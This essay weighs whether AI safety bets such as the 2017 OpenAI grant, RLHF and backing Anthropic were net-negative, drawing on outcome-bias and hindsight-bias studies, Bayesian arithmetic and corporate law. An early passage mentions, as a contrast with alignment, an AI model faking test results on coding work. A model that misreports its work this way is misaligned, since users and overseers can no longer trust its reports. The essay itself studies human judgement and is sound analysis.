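# Outcome bias and counterfactual uncertainty in judging AI safety bets net-negative

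## What is being claimed when a safety bet is called net-negative?

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe, at worst human extinction. Over the past decade, people in the field have made some large bets, meaning decisions under uncertainty to reduce the risk from AI. Critics, many of them insiders, now say that three of these bets increased the risk. The first is the funder Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to the AI laboratory OpenAI. The second is the development of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. The third is the field's backing of Anthropic, a company that former OpenAI researchers founded in the name of safety.

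Critics of a safety bet usually call it "net-negative", meaning that, with all effects counted, things are worse than they would have been without it. Some of the people they criticise disagree. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF from 2017 to 2020, writes in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that he still stands behind his reasons for doing that work and is not persuaded by arguments that its overall impact was negative.

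Much of the dispute depends on the difference between capabilities, which are what an AI system can do, and alignment, which is whether it does what its makers intend. A model that can write working software has a capability. If it writes the software its user asked for and does not fake the test results, it is aligned to that extent. Richard Ngo, who worked at the AI company DeepMind and then at OpenAI, recounts in *What just happened?* (2026) that the field's nominal plan was to advance alignment faster than capabilities. But one piece of work can advance both. A model that follows instructions better is easier to control and also easier to sell, and sales attract investment in building stronger models.

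Competition is a further worry, because a bet that strengthens one careful company can raise the risk if the others speed up in response. Financial Express' *Who will put on the brakes first?* explains that OpenAI could lose its lead if it held back a model for six more months of safety testing while Anthropic or Google carried on. Each company may prefer a slower industry, but none wants to slow down alone.

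### Four claims under one label

People who call a bet net-negative may be making any of these claims, and often make several at once:

1. Something bad followed the bet.
2. The bet made things worse than they would otherwise have been.
3. The bet's expected effect was negative, given what people could have known at the time.
4. The people who made the bet decided badly.

An action can make things worse even though its expected effect was positive, as a medical example with known odds shows. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) describes an experiment in which students read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. In one version of the story, the physician operates and the man dies. Something bad followed, and the operation made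 things worse, since he could have expected another ten years without it. Yet its expected effect was positive. Even if the figure of 70 leaves out patients who die in surgery, a 92% chance of fifteen more years gives an average of 13.8 years, compared with ten without the operation. Nothing in the story suggests that the physician decided badly.

Suppose instead that the man had an undetected illness that would have killed him the same week. His death still followed the operation, but the operation shortened his life by only a few days. A critic who cites OpenAI's later conduct against the 2017 grant faces the same problem. That conduct may have been reckless, but the critic must still show that OpenAI would have behaved better, or mattered less, without the money. The blog post *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, by henryaj, lists what people worried about AI went on to help build,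 including RLHF, the research on scaling up language models, and Anthropic. The list shows that they took part, but not how much difference they made, and the post concedes that perhaps all of it would have happened anyway.

A bet can also be harmful even if nothing bad happens afterward. If it raises the chance of a catastrophe from 9% to 10%, there is still a 90% chance that no catastrophe happens and everyone involved looks vindicated.

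The claim about expected effect and the claim about the decision-makers are harder to separate, but they can differ because decision-makers may lack information that others have. Suppose a funder checks everything a company will show, while the company's own staff already know that its safety promises are hollow. On all the information that existed at the time, the grant had a negative expected effect, but the funder may have done as well as anyone could from outside. Someone can also make a good bet for bad reasons, such as joining a promising project for the prestige while barely considering its safety benefits.

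In his essay, Ngo is not confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world, because judging that would take large-scale reasoning about consequences that he says he cannot do reliably. He is confident that people who tend to produce the opposite of their stated goals, a pattern he calls "pessimization", cannot be trusted with great power. This position is coherent, but it depends on claims about effects more than it first appears to, because whether somebody produced the opposite of a goal depends on which goal is meant. If the goal was to advance alignment faster than capabilities, the record of who built what partly answers the question. But if it was to lower the risk of catastrophe, the accusation requires the same causal judgement that Ngo says he cannot make reliably.

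A judgement about a bet is ex ante if it rests on what people could have known when they made the bet, and ex post if it rests on what they know afterwards. The claim that a bet made things worse is ex post, while the claim that its expected effect was negative is ex ante. New facts about how the bet turned out cannot by themselves make the ex ante claim true.

### What an effect is, and why nobody can read it off

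The causal claim has a simple form:

effect of the bet = value of the world with the bet − value of the world without it

The sign of a bet is the sign of this difference. For a bet on AI safety, a positive sign means less risk and a negative sign means more. A sign reversal is a bet that people reasonably expected to reduce risk but that increased it. Calling a bet a sign reversal is a narrower charge than calling it "net-negative", and a kinder one, because the critic grants that the people involved had good grounds. Someone who says that the OpenAI grant was plainly foolish from the start is therefore not alleging a sign reversal.

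Neither term on the right-hand side can be measured. We cannot observe the world without the bet. We live in the world with it, but the value of that world depends mostly on the probability of an event that has not happened. Insurers can estimate the risk of house fires because thousands of houses burn every year. There is no such record for AI catastrophes, so estimates rest on opinion. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at large AI conferences, in which over half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power at 10% or more.

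Individual estimates also change a great deal. In January 2026, David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the probability of extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress in alignment research, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. That is a drop of at least 32 percentage points in one well-informed person's judgement. Someone who claims that a single grant changed the risk by one percentage point is claiming an effect less than a thirtieth of that size.

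Waiting will not settle the matter either. If no catastrophe ever comes, the risk may have been low or humanity may have been lucky. If one does come, it will still be unclear whether the odds beforehand were 5% or 50%. In practice, people judge these bets by things they can observe, such as model capabilities, investment in the industry, the number of companies competing at the frontier and the amount of alignment research. Drawing conclusions about risk from any of these requires a theory of how it affects risk, and those theories are disputed.

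### Good decisions with bad outcomes

Suppose a bet is known to have an 80% chance of +10 and a 20% chance of −20, in any unit of benefit. Its expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = +4, so it is worth making even though it does serious damage one time in five. A hundred independent bets like it would produce roughly 800 units of gain and 400 of loss. The damage alone therefore does not show that the bet was a mistake, and a critic who thinks it was has to dispute the odds or the payoffs. The expected value falls below zero if the chance of harm exceeds one in three with the same payoffs, or if the possible harm exceeds 40 units with the same odds and gain.

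Baron and Hershey quote the decision theorist Ward Edwards, who held that every real decision is a bet and that its quality "must depend on the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome". Some people would refuse even a favourable bet if the possible loss were irreversible, as extinction would be, because such a loss can't be averaged out over repeated bets. This is a serious objection to expected value as a standard, but it is an ex ante objection, which someone could have raised just as well before the bet was made.

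The table pairs good and bad decisions with good and bad outcomes. The good decision is the bet just described. The bad decision has the same payoffs with the odds swapped, so its expected value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 20 = −14.

| | Good outcome (+10) | Bad outcome (−20) |
|---|---|---|
| **Good decision** (expected value +4) | Deserved success, 80% of the time | Bad luck, 20% of the time |
| **Bad decision** (expected value −14) | Dumb luck, 20% of the time | Deserved failure, 80% of the time |

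A sign reversal belongs in the top right-hand cell. Strictly, calling a bet "net-negative" places it in the right-hand column but doesn't specify the row. People tend to assume a row anyway, partly through outcome bias (rating the same decision, made on the same information, as worse because it turned out badly) and partly through hindsight bias (overestimating how predictable an outcome was once they know it).

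The bottom left-hand cell, where a bad decision has a good outcome, gets less attention than it should. Farnam Street, a website on decision-making, calls it perhaps the worst place to be, because people who were merely lucky think they earned the result and keep deciding the same way. Baron and Hershey remark that people don't usually set up a commission of inquiry into a policy that turned out well. A list of AI safety bets now under attack is therefore a poor sample of the field's bad decisions, because it leaves out the reckless ones that happened to do no visible harm.

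### Why the sign matters more than the size

Critics could also complain that a bet achieved too little, which is a milder charge with a different remedy. A grant that reduces risk slightly, when the same money would have reduced it much more elsewhere, is wasteful but not net-negative, and more money for it would still do a little good. If a grant increases risk, more money does more harm, and so does every able person its supporters recruit. The right course would have been to stop the grant or never make it.

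80,000 Hours' *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse* points out that the more important a problem is, the worse it is to set back work on it, and that each person has more influence over the direction of a neglected field. It contrasts this with work where the downside is more or less capped, such as writing a novel. AI safety in the 2010s was a small field concerned with the survival of humanity, so both points applied to it, and its potential downside was far larger than a novelist's.

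Whether a bet raised or lowered the risk matters little if the effect was tiny, and the estimates are too rough to settle the question anyway. A long debate is worthwhile when the effect was probably large and informed people still disagree about its direction.

### Harm by whose values

Some of that disagreement is about how to weigh benefits against risk, not about facts about the past. A research programme might lower the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point through better alignment and raise it by two points by speeding up capabilities. The programme is net-negative if only risk counts, but faster progress also brings benefits sooner. Business Standard's *The canary in the AI coal mine*, which warns about the AI race, grants that AI could transform food production and research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease. It treats as open how quickly the technology should advance and what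 should be given up for it. A reader who thinks that getting cures several years earlier outweighs one percentage point of risk will judge the same programme net-positive.

Even people who care only about catastrophe disagree about how fast AI should advance. Some have argued that holding AI back creates an overhang, a buildup of unused room for fast progress, which makes the eventual advance more abrupt and more dangerous. On that view, speeding up early can make the world safer. Ngo rejects this view, arguing that on the most obvious model of progress, work done earlier lets people do more later. This dispute is about how the world works, so evidence could in principle bear on it, unlike the question of how much weight to give to earlier cures.

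At the extreme, some people might not regard the replacement of humanity as a loss. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) claims that some utilitarians at AI companies (people who judge actions by the total well-being they produce) imagine a universe filled with blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to bring it about. He opposes this view. If anyone does hold it, they could agree with him about every consequence of a bet and still disagree about whether the bet is net-negative.

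The people behind the three disputed bets said they meant to make AI safer, so people with different values can all judge the bets by whether they did that. Somebody who welcomes rapid progress can accept that a bet raised the risk of catastrophe and still think the added risk was justified, as long as they keep the two judgements separate.

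## How far does knowing the outcome distort judgement of a decision?

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how knowing an outcome affects people's judgement. They usually give people the same story with different endings and compare the answers, so any consistent gap must come from the ending. The gaps are often large, and they appear even among people who think the ending should not count. It is less clear how well these results apply to AI safety bets, because most of the stories are much simpler than any real grant.

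### The same operation with two endings

The bypass operation with the 8% death rate comes from the first of five experiments by Baron and Hershey. Twenty undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite decision inexcusable). A rating of 0 meant the decision and its opposite were equally good. The cases included seven pairs that were identical except that the treatment succeeded in one case and failed in the other. Baron and Hershey asked the students to rate the decision itself and the thinking behind it, and placed the two cases in each pair as far apart in the questionnaire as possible.

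Students rated a physician's decision to operate on a heart patient 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. On their scale, the first score roughly means that the decision was correct but the opposite would also have been reasonable, and the second means that it was about a toss-up. Across all seven pairs of successful and failed cases, success raised the rating by an average of 0.70. Students rated the successful case higher in 44.3% of comparisons, the failed case higher in 9.3%, and both the same in 46.4%. Many who gave the same rating said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it.

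The researchers asked the last eight students whether they should have taken the outcome into account. Seven said no and one was unsure, but the seven still rated successes higher. Four of the eight said they had ignored the outcome, yet each of them rated the successful cases higher, by 0.29 to 1.43 points. Eight people are too few to measure the effect precisely, but their answers suggest that a critic's sincere claim to have ignored the outcome is weak evidence that they did.

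Readers of a medical story may suspect that the physician knew something the story leaves out. Baron and Hershey therefore ran another experiment, in which 40 people rated decisions about simple gambles on a scale from −30 to 30. A fair roulette wheel settled each gamble. In one story, a man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. People rated his decision to gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Across all the gambles, they rated decisions 9.91 points higher after a win than after a loss.

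The result of the option he turned down also affected the ratings. When the man took the safe $200, his decision scored 9.3 if he then learned that he would have won the $300, and 15.1 if he learned that he would have won nothing. On average, the result of the rejected option shifted ratings by 5.03 points, about half as much as the man's own result did. The raters knew how the other option would have turned out, whereas a critic of an AI safety grant has to imagine it.

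In their last experiment, the luckier person was also the worse decision-maker. Students in a class on decision-making imagined a classmate choosing decks of cards for both of them, with $20 each for a red card. One deck was half red, and the other, the mystery deck, had an unknown mix. In two of the versions, the classmate drew from the mystery deck and then switched to the ordinary one, drawing two red cards in one version and two black cards in the other. Switching makes sense after a black card, because the mystery deck is then more likely to have few red cards, but not after a red one. Students still preferred the classmate who drew two red cards. After the two wins, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose for them and one became less willing. After the two losses, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

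### When each person sees only one ending

No student in the card experiment saw both endings. Psychologists call this a between-participants design because it compares different people. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, used this design to repeat the heart operation study with 692 people recruited online. They preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting any data. Each participant read one version of the story, in which either the physician or the patient decided on the operation, and it either succeeded or failed. Participants had to answer questions about the story correctly, including one on the death rate, before they could continue.

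The table compares the average ratings with those from 1988, on the same scale from −3 to 3.

| Study and decision-maker | After success | After failure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988, physician | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.90 |
| 1988, patient | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 2023, physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.36 |
| 2023, patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

Researchers often express such gaps as d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, a d of 0.8 is large. In the replication, d was 1.1 for the physician's decision and 0.77 for the patient's.

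A between-participants design, in which each person sees only one outcome, is closer to real hindsight because critics also see only one. Nobody judges the OpenAI grant alongside an otherwise identical grant after which the company stayed small and cautious. People who see both outcomes can also notice what the researchers are varying and keep their answers consistent, as many of the 1988 students did.

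However, the design may not explain the whole increase, because the two studies also drew on different kinds of participants and the replication used a single story. *The limits of the foreign language effect on decision-making* reports outcome-bias experiments with both designs, in which people rated a doctor's decision from 1 to 7. The gap was 0.42 or 0.54, depending on the language of the story, when each person saw one ending, and only slightly smaller, at 0.37 or 0.48, when each person saw both.

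Aiyer and colleagues also found outcome bias among participants who said the outcome should not count. The effect size was d = 0.64, but this group had only 44 people, and the plausible range runs from 0.21 to 1.08. Most of the others thought the outcome should count, with average answers above 4 on a five-point scale. Some of what the researchers call bias may therefore be a considered view that a decision should be judged by its result. That view is hard to defend in this story, because the participants already knew the odds and so learned nothing from the man's death about what the physician could have known.

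Neither version of the heart experiment included people who learned of the decision but not its result. The gap between ratings after success and after failure could therefore mean that failure makes people too harsh, that success makes them too generous, or both. So the experiments give no reason to think that critics of failed AI bets are more biased than admirers of successful ones.

### How hindsight changes the odds

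In these experiments, people's judgement of the decision changed with the outcome even though they knew the odds. Hindsight bias changes what people believe the odds were. If they come to think a danger was likely, a decision that ignored it looks worse. Baron and Hershey point out that in real life both biases can act together and distort a judgement more than either would alone.

The classic demonstration is Fischhoff's 1975 paper *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (reprinted in 2003). Students in Israel read short accounts of unfamiliar events, including a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. For some students, the account ended with a sentence giving one of the outcomes as the true one. Different groups read different endings, so most of these "true" outcomes were false.

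Students who did not know the outcome gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average. Those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. Reading that the Gurkhas had won raised the estimated probability of a Gurkha victory from 21.3% to 38.4%. In all 24 comparisons, reading that an outcome had happened raised its estimated probability, by an average of 10.8 percentage points and a maximum of 23.4.

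The ending also changed which facts seemed important. The account said that British officers had learned caution only after sharp setbacks. Students who read that the British won rated this fact 5.78 on a seven-point scale of relevance, while those who read that the Gurkhas won rated it 4.11. A critic reading the file on an old grant may similarly pick out the warning that later seemed to come true and pass over the others.

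FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one successful replication of Fischhoff's work and two failures. In the successful one, *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen and colleagues (2021) found a d of 0.60 among 890 people. In *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) preregistered a replication with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference. When they pooled all their comparisons, d was 0.12. The two failures may come from one project, since both combined Fischhoff's test with measures of depressive symptoms and reported the result in nearly the same words. Still, the size of the bias in this kind of task is less settled than its fame suggests.

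A moderate shift in the estimated odds can reverse a verdict. The bet described earlier, with an 80% chance of +10 and a 20% chance of −20, has an expected value of +4. If it fails and a critic overestimates the chance of failure by Fischhoff's average of 10.8 points, the critic sees a 30.8% chance of failure and an expected value of 0.692 × 10 − 0.308 × 20 = +0.76, which is less than a fifth of the original value. With the largest shift Fischhoff found, 23.4 points, the chance of failure becomes 43.4% and the expected value −3.02. The critic then sincerely believes the bet was foolish from the start, although only the estimate of the odds has changed.

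People also misremember their own forecasts. In early 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Two weeks to six months after the trips, the researchers asked the same people to recall their estimates. People overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened, and underestimated those they had given to events they believed had not. Of the experiments described here, this one comes closest to a test on real policy.

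There is reason to be cautious when somebody says they always knew a grant would backfire. A dated forecast is much better evidence than a memory of one. The same applies to a funder who remembers weighing a risk carefully. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) describes underestimating how much one had to learn as a form of overconfidence. Someone who wrongly remembers making a correct forecast has little reason to change how they forecast.

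### Judging a safety decision after a flood

Fischhoff's students only had to estimate probabilities. *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) studied how hindsight affects judgement of a safety decision. The 76 participants, all Stanford undergraduates, watched slides and listened to a roughly half-hour recording about a city that had built a drawbridge. The bridge was not used in winter, but ice or debris could jam beneath it then and flood the land upstream. An operator who could raise the bridge in time would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would do about $1,000,000 of damage. The operator was therefore worth hiring if the chance of a preventable flood was above 10% a year.

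The recording did not state that probability, so participants had to estimate it from six witnesses' testimony. One group heard the testimony as a planning hearing and decided whether to hire the operator. The others heard it as a trial after a flood, in which the owner of a damaged bakery was suing the city for not hiring the operator. The judge told this group to use only the information that had been available when the city decided.

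In the planning group, 24% (6 of 25) would have hired the operator. Of those judging after the flood, 57% (29 of 51) held the city liable for not hiring one. Most people who knew about the flood therefore faulted the city for a decision that about three quarters of the planning group would have made.

The testimony suggests that the planning group's answer was more defensible. The river had reached dangerous levels in five of the previous 60 years, or about 8%, and a flood like the one in the story also required something to jam under the bridge. However, the witnesses disagreed about how often boats broke loose and drifted downstream.

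The experiment does not show exactly how the flood changed people's minds. Participants looking back gave higher probabilities overall, which is consistent with hindsight bias. But those who held the city liable gave an average of 17.8%, close to the 15.9% from planners who wanted the operator. People may have decided on a verdict first and then chosen a probability above or below 10% to match. Kamin and Rachlinski also accept that people may be more inclined to look for someone to blame in a trial than in a planning meeting.

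Professional experience may not protect against the bias. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises a study in which judges who knew harm had followed were more likely to find negligence. They also believed they would have foreseen the harm to a much greater extent than judges without that knowledge actually did.

The city was accused of failing to act, whereas critics of the AI safety bets object to actions that were taken. Knowing the outcome could distort judgement in either case. If Open Philanthropy had turned OpenAI down and OpenAI had then behaved recklessly, people might now be blaming the funder for passing up a chance to influence the company.

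### Coaches who change a team after bad luck

Laboratory participants have little at stake, and they usually judge other people's decisions. Professional basketball offers a test on experts judging their own decisions. Lefgren, Platt and Price (2015), in *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, examined when coaches in the National Basketball Association (NBA) change their strategy. A coach should learn something from a heavy defeat, but a one-point result is almost no evidence of which team is better. *The Blame Game*, a Behavioral Scientist piece in which Price describes the work, reports that teams that win by one point and teams that lose by one point have nearly identical records over the previous five games and the next five.

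Coaches responded to the difference anyway. Across more than 20,000 games, they were 17% more likely to change their starting line-up after a narrow loss than after a narrow win. They also reacted to the opposing team's luck with free throws. These shots are unguarded, so a coach can do almost nothing to make opponents miss them. If opponents made 80% of their free throws instead of 70%, the chance of a line-up change rose by about half a percentage point. The effect is small but revealing, because opponents' free throws provide so little information about the coach's decisions.

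The economists found that the hasty changes led to roughly one extra loss per team each season, according to BYU News' *moral victories might spare you losing again*, and every coach in the sample was affected. Coaches also reacted too little to narrow wins. Lefgren, Platt and Price (2011), in a working paper also titled *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, had already found that American football coaches revise their strategy after narrow losses.

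A coach whose employer cares only about results may change the line-up to be seen doing something, so the change doesn't directly measure what the coach thinks of an earlier decision. But in that case the employer is judging by outcomes. People who run AI safety organisations could face similar pressure from donors and colleagues, who may demand a change of strategy after a visible failure but not after an equally risky strategy succeeds by luck.

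### What reduces the bias

Telling people to ignore the outcome does little. Fischhoff asked another group to answer as they would have without knowing what had happened, and the average shift was 9.2 points instead of 10.8. When he asked people to guess the answers of students who had not known the outcome, the shift was 8.7 points. Neither reduction was statistically significant.

Kamin and Rachlinski reviewed earlier research and found that urging people to try harder, paying them for unbiased answers and warning them about the bias had all failed. Some researchers had reduced the bias by having people consider how events could have turned out differently, but no known method removed it completely. In the flood experiment, the judge tried a similar approach with one group, reminding them that hindsight is always 20/20 and asking them to think of all the ways events might have gone otherwise.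 This made almost no difference: 56.0% of that group held the city liable, compared with 57.7% of the group without the instruction.

One possible reason is that nobody checked whether participants did the exercise. In the successful studies, people had to give reasons another outcome might have occurred or list facts that supported it. Before giving a verdict, someone reviewing the 2017 grant could likewise write down how OpenAI might plausibly have become more cautious and which facts known in 2017 suggested that it would. On this evidence, this exercise would probably reduce the bias but not eliminate it.

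Another possible remedy is to have people judge both endings side by side. The gap was smaller in 1988, when students saw both endings, than in 2023, when each person saw one, by about a third for the physician's decision and about 70% for the patient's. But *The limits of the foreign language effect on decision-making* compared the two formats directly and found that seeing both endings reduced the gap by only about a tenth. *Refinement of Outcome Bias Measurement in the Parental Decision-Making Context* found a very large effect (d = 1.69) even though the same 46 people judged decisions with both good and bad endings. That effect size is not strictly comparable with those from separate groups, but it shows that seeing both kinds of ending does not reliably remove the bias.

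The surest way to keep the outcome from distorting judgement is to hide it from the people judging. Kamin and Rachlinski discuss a proposal for courts to decide whether a defendant was negligent before the jury learns what harm followed. They think this may be the only complete remedy but doubt it would be practical, because jurors can guess from the fact of a trial that something went wrong. Hiding the outcome is even harder for the three AI bets. For example, almost anyone qualified to judge the grant to OpenAI already knows what happened to OpenAI.

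### From operations and gambles to AI safety bets

None of these experiments asked people to judge an AI safety bet, and AI safety bets lack the stated odds that helped make the main outcome-bias experiments informative. Participants in the heart experiments knew the risk, but nobody had a reliable figure for the chance that funding OpenAI would backfire. When the odds are unknown, a bad outcome can be evidence that they were worse than people thought, so a critic who thinks less of the grant today may be learning as well as showing bias. But unknown odds also leave more room for hindsight bias, as in the flood experiment, where participants had to estimate the probability themselves.

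The AI bets also lack a clear outcome. Everyone who reads the story about the patient agrees on whether the patient lived or died. With the AI bets, people disagree about whether things have gone badly, and the final outcome may be decades away. A critic's verdict may therefore depend on whichever development is most prominent at the time, such as a safety scandal at one of the companies or a breakthrough in alignment. If outcome bias works the same way here, opinions of the original decision would rise and fall with the news, even if nobody learned anything new about what the decision-makers had known.

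For both reasons, the effect sizes cannot serve as a correction. A patient's death lowered the rating of a heart operation by 1.36 points, but it would make no sense to add 1.36 points to a critic's rating of the OpenAI grant. The experiments do give good reason to expect some distortion, and to doubt that experts or people who know about the bias are exempt.

Even if a critic is probably biased, the verdict may still be right. Kamin and Rachlinski suggest that people may have a "foresight bias", underestimating dangers that have not yet materialised. If the people who made the AI safety bets did this, hindsight could raise a critic's estimate of the danger and bring it closer to the true odds than the decision-makers' estimates were.

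## When is a bad outcome fair evidence of a bad decision?

Participants in the outcome-bias experiments knew everything relevant that the decision-maker had known, so they could learn nothing about the quality of the decision from its outcome. Critics of a real bet rarely know that much. Baron and Hershey accept that, in that case, a bad outcome can count against the decision-maker.

### What the critic does not know

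Baron and Hershey divide information by who has it. Actor information is what only the decision-maker knows at the time, judge information is what only the person evaluating the decision later knows, and joint information is what both know. For a grant to an AI company, the company's published charter is joint information. What its founders told the funder in private is actor information, and how the company behaved over the following years is judge information.

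The outcome doesn't directly affect the quality of the decision, but it may be a clue to what the decision maker knew. Baron and Hershey discuss a 1981 study in which nurses read about a colleague's lapse, such as leaving a bed railing down. Learning that the patient had fallen out of bed changed how likely the nurses thought a fall had been. That could be hindsight bias, but it could also be a reasonable inference, because a patient who fell may have been confused or sleeping badly, and the nurse on duty would have known that.

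Someone who knows only the outcome, as most people do just after a space-shuttle accident, can reasonably suspect a bad decision. Baron and Hershey add that outcomes deserve particular weight when decision-makers have a motive to mislead the people evaluating them.

Both conditions are common in AI companies and foundations. Foundations learn much of what they know about a grantee in confidence, and they rarely want to embarrass an organisation they have just funded. In a comment on Ngo's essay *What just happened?*, someone who joined DeepMind's communications and policy staff in 2018 recalls that the company monitored everything its researchers said in public and guided them to dismiss questions about existential risk as science-fiction alarmism. The commenter says it took months of internal lobbying to relax this. DeepMind's public statements from those years would have told an outsider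 little about what its safety researchers believed.

Ngo concluded that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had lied about his motives. By Ngo's account, Altman argued that faster progress in algorithms would help use up a hardware overhang, but Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add to the supply of hardware. Altman may have changed his mind or had several motives. Even so, when decision-makers benefit from being believed, a critic should rely less on their stated reasons and more on what they did and what followed.

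Guesses about what a decision-maker knew can still be wrong. Ngo's essay originally contrasted people who held back dangerous findings with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, who had supposedly been unwilling to hold back OpenAI's paper on scaling laws. Ngo had no inside information and inferred this because Amodei led the work and the paper came out. One commenter replied that publication had been delayed by about six months, and another had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei opposed publication. Ngo retracted the claim.

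### How far a failure should change the verdict

Suppose that 70% of decisions of a certain kind are careful, and that bad results follow 30% of careful decisions and 60% of careless ones. Out of 100 such decisions, 70 are careful, of which 21 turn out badly, and 30 are careless, of which 18 turn out badly. That makes 39 bad results, 21 of which followed careful decisions:

chance of care, given a bad result = (0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.21 / 0.39 ≈ 54%

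The failure is fair evidence of carelessness, but the decision was still more likely careful than not. By the same arithmetic, a good result raises the probability that the decision was careful from 70% to about 80%, so a critic who thinks less of people after failures should also think more of them after successes.

How much a bad outcome lowers the probability that a decision was careful depends on how much more often careless decisions fail than careful ones. If careless decisions fail 35% of the time instead of 60%, a bad outcome lowers that probability only to 67%. In a field where even careful people often fail, as early AI safety may have been, one failure is weak evidence that someone was careless.

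A bad result also changes the critic's judgment less when the critic knows more about how the decision-maker reasoned. If memos and minutes have made the critic 95% confident that the decision was careful, a bad result lowers that to about 90%. If the critic knows the reasoning and the odds completely, the result doesn't change the judgment at all, because even careful decisions sometimes fail.

Several failures by the same person are stronger evidence of bad decisions than one failure, provided they have separate causes. The table assumes that the person is either careful every time or careless every time.

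| What the critic learns | Chance that the person is careful |
|---|---|
| No results yet | 70% |
| One bad result | 54% |
| Two bad results with separate causes | 37% |
| Three bad results with separate causes | 23% |
| Three bad results that always occur together | 54% |

Three bets on AI companies might all go wrong because investors suddenly pour money into the industry. A critic who treats them as three independent failures would put the probability that the bets were made carefully at 23%, when the evidence supports something closer to 54%.

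People can also learn about the odds from a bad result, as they did from a black card from the mystery deck. Baron and Hershey point out that this helps only in a series of similar decisions. A funder who has watched one safety-minded company turn aggressively commercial should think the next one more likely to do the same. The original grant looks worse only if the funder could have learned the odds before making it.

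### Did anyone see the harm coming?

A critic can find out what a decision-maker could have known by looking for people who predicted the harm in writing before the decision. The critic should ask who they were, what reasons they gave, and how many similar warnings proved false.

The reasons behind a warning matter because someone can predict harm correctly for the wrong reasons. Someone who said in 2017 that OpenAI would give dangerous technology away to everybody did not foresee that it would keep its best models secret and race to sell them. The funder could have heeded that warning and secured a promise of secrecy without making anyone safer.

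False alarms are easy to overlook because people rarely reread them. Suppose a foundation makes 100 grants and receives written warnings about 40 of them. Ten grants backfire, including 6 that had warnings. Grants with warnings backfired 15% of the time, compared with about 7% for the others, so the warnings were informative. But with the payoffs used earlier, +10 for success and −20 for harm, a grant was worth making unless its chance of harm exceeded one in three. On those figures, the foundation was right to make all 40 grants, even though a critic could now produce six warnings that seem to prove it was reckless. To show that it should have refused one of those six grants, the critic would need to find something in the warning that distinguished it from the 34 false alarms.

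A lack of warnings is weak evidence that nobody saw the danger, because people may have been afraid to speak. Ngo recalls that before ChatGPT there was very little public discussion of whether the field should criticise AI companies. When he reread one of the few posts that raised the subject, he found he had downvoted it, probably because he was scared of alienating OpenAI.

Praise from a likely critic can be evidence that the harm was hard to foresee. One commenter told Ngo that Eliezer Yudkowsky, among the most pessimistic people in the field, had liked an early paper on RLHF. Ngo replied that this somewhat inclined him to think the research "was a reasonable bet at the time, and just looks bad in hindsight". However, another commenter explained that Yudkowsky was praising a follow-up paper on summarising text, because its researchers had realised that the method would break down under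 too much optimisation and had measured the effect. Yudkowsky could admire that and still expect the research to speed up capabilities, so Ngo may have conceded more than the evidence required.

### Reviewing the process, as company law does

Judges face a similar problem when shareholders sue a company's directors over a decision that lost money. Many American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts apply the business judgment rule. Under this rule, the court presumes that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed the decision was in the company's interest. Unless the shareholders rebut that presumption, the court does not consider whether the decision was wise.

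In 2009, a Delaware court dismissed shareholders' claims that Citigroup's directors were liable for failing to monitor the bank's exposure to subprime mortgages, which had led to enormous losses. The shareholders cited public signs that the housing market was getting worse, but the court held that these signs did not show the directors had knowingly neglected their duties.

The rule can also count against directors whose decision turned out well. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of Trans Union had agreed to sell the company for $55 a share when the shares traded at about $38. They approved the sale at a two-hour meeting, without a valuation study and without reading the agreement. Delaware's Supreme Court found them grossly negligent despite the premium. If the court had started from the result, it might never have examined that meeting.

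Courts look harder at the decision itself when directors had a personal stake in it, and may require them to prove that the deal was fair. A reviewer of AI safety bets could follow the same order, asking first whether the people deciding stood to gain money or influence, then what they read and whom they consulted, and only then how things turned out.

The law's leniency toward directors is harder to justify for people who fund AI companies. Shareholders choose to invest, can sell, and can spread their money over many companies, so they benefit when directors take reasonable risks. People who would die in an AI catastrophe never agreed to the bet and have no way to spread the risk. It would therefore be reasonable to demand more care from a funder of AI companies than courts demand from a board. Reviewing how a decision was made can also reward paperwork, since people who expect a review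 have a reason to commission reports they don't intend to read.

### Can blame follow the result anyway?

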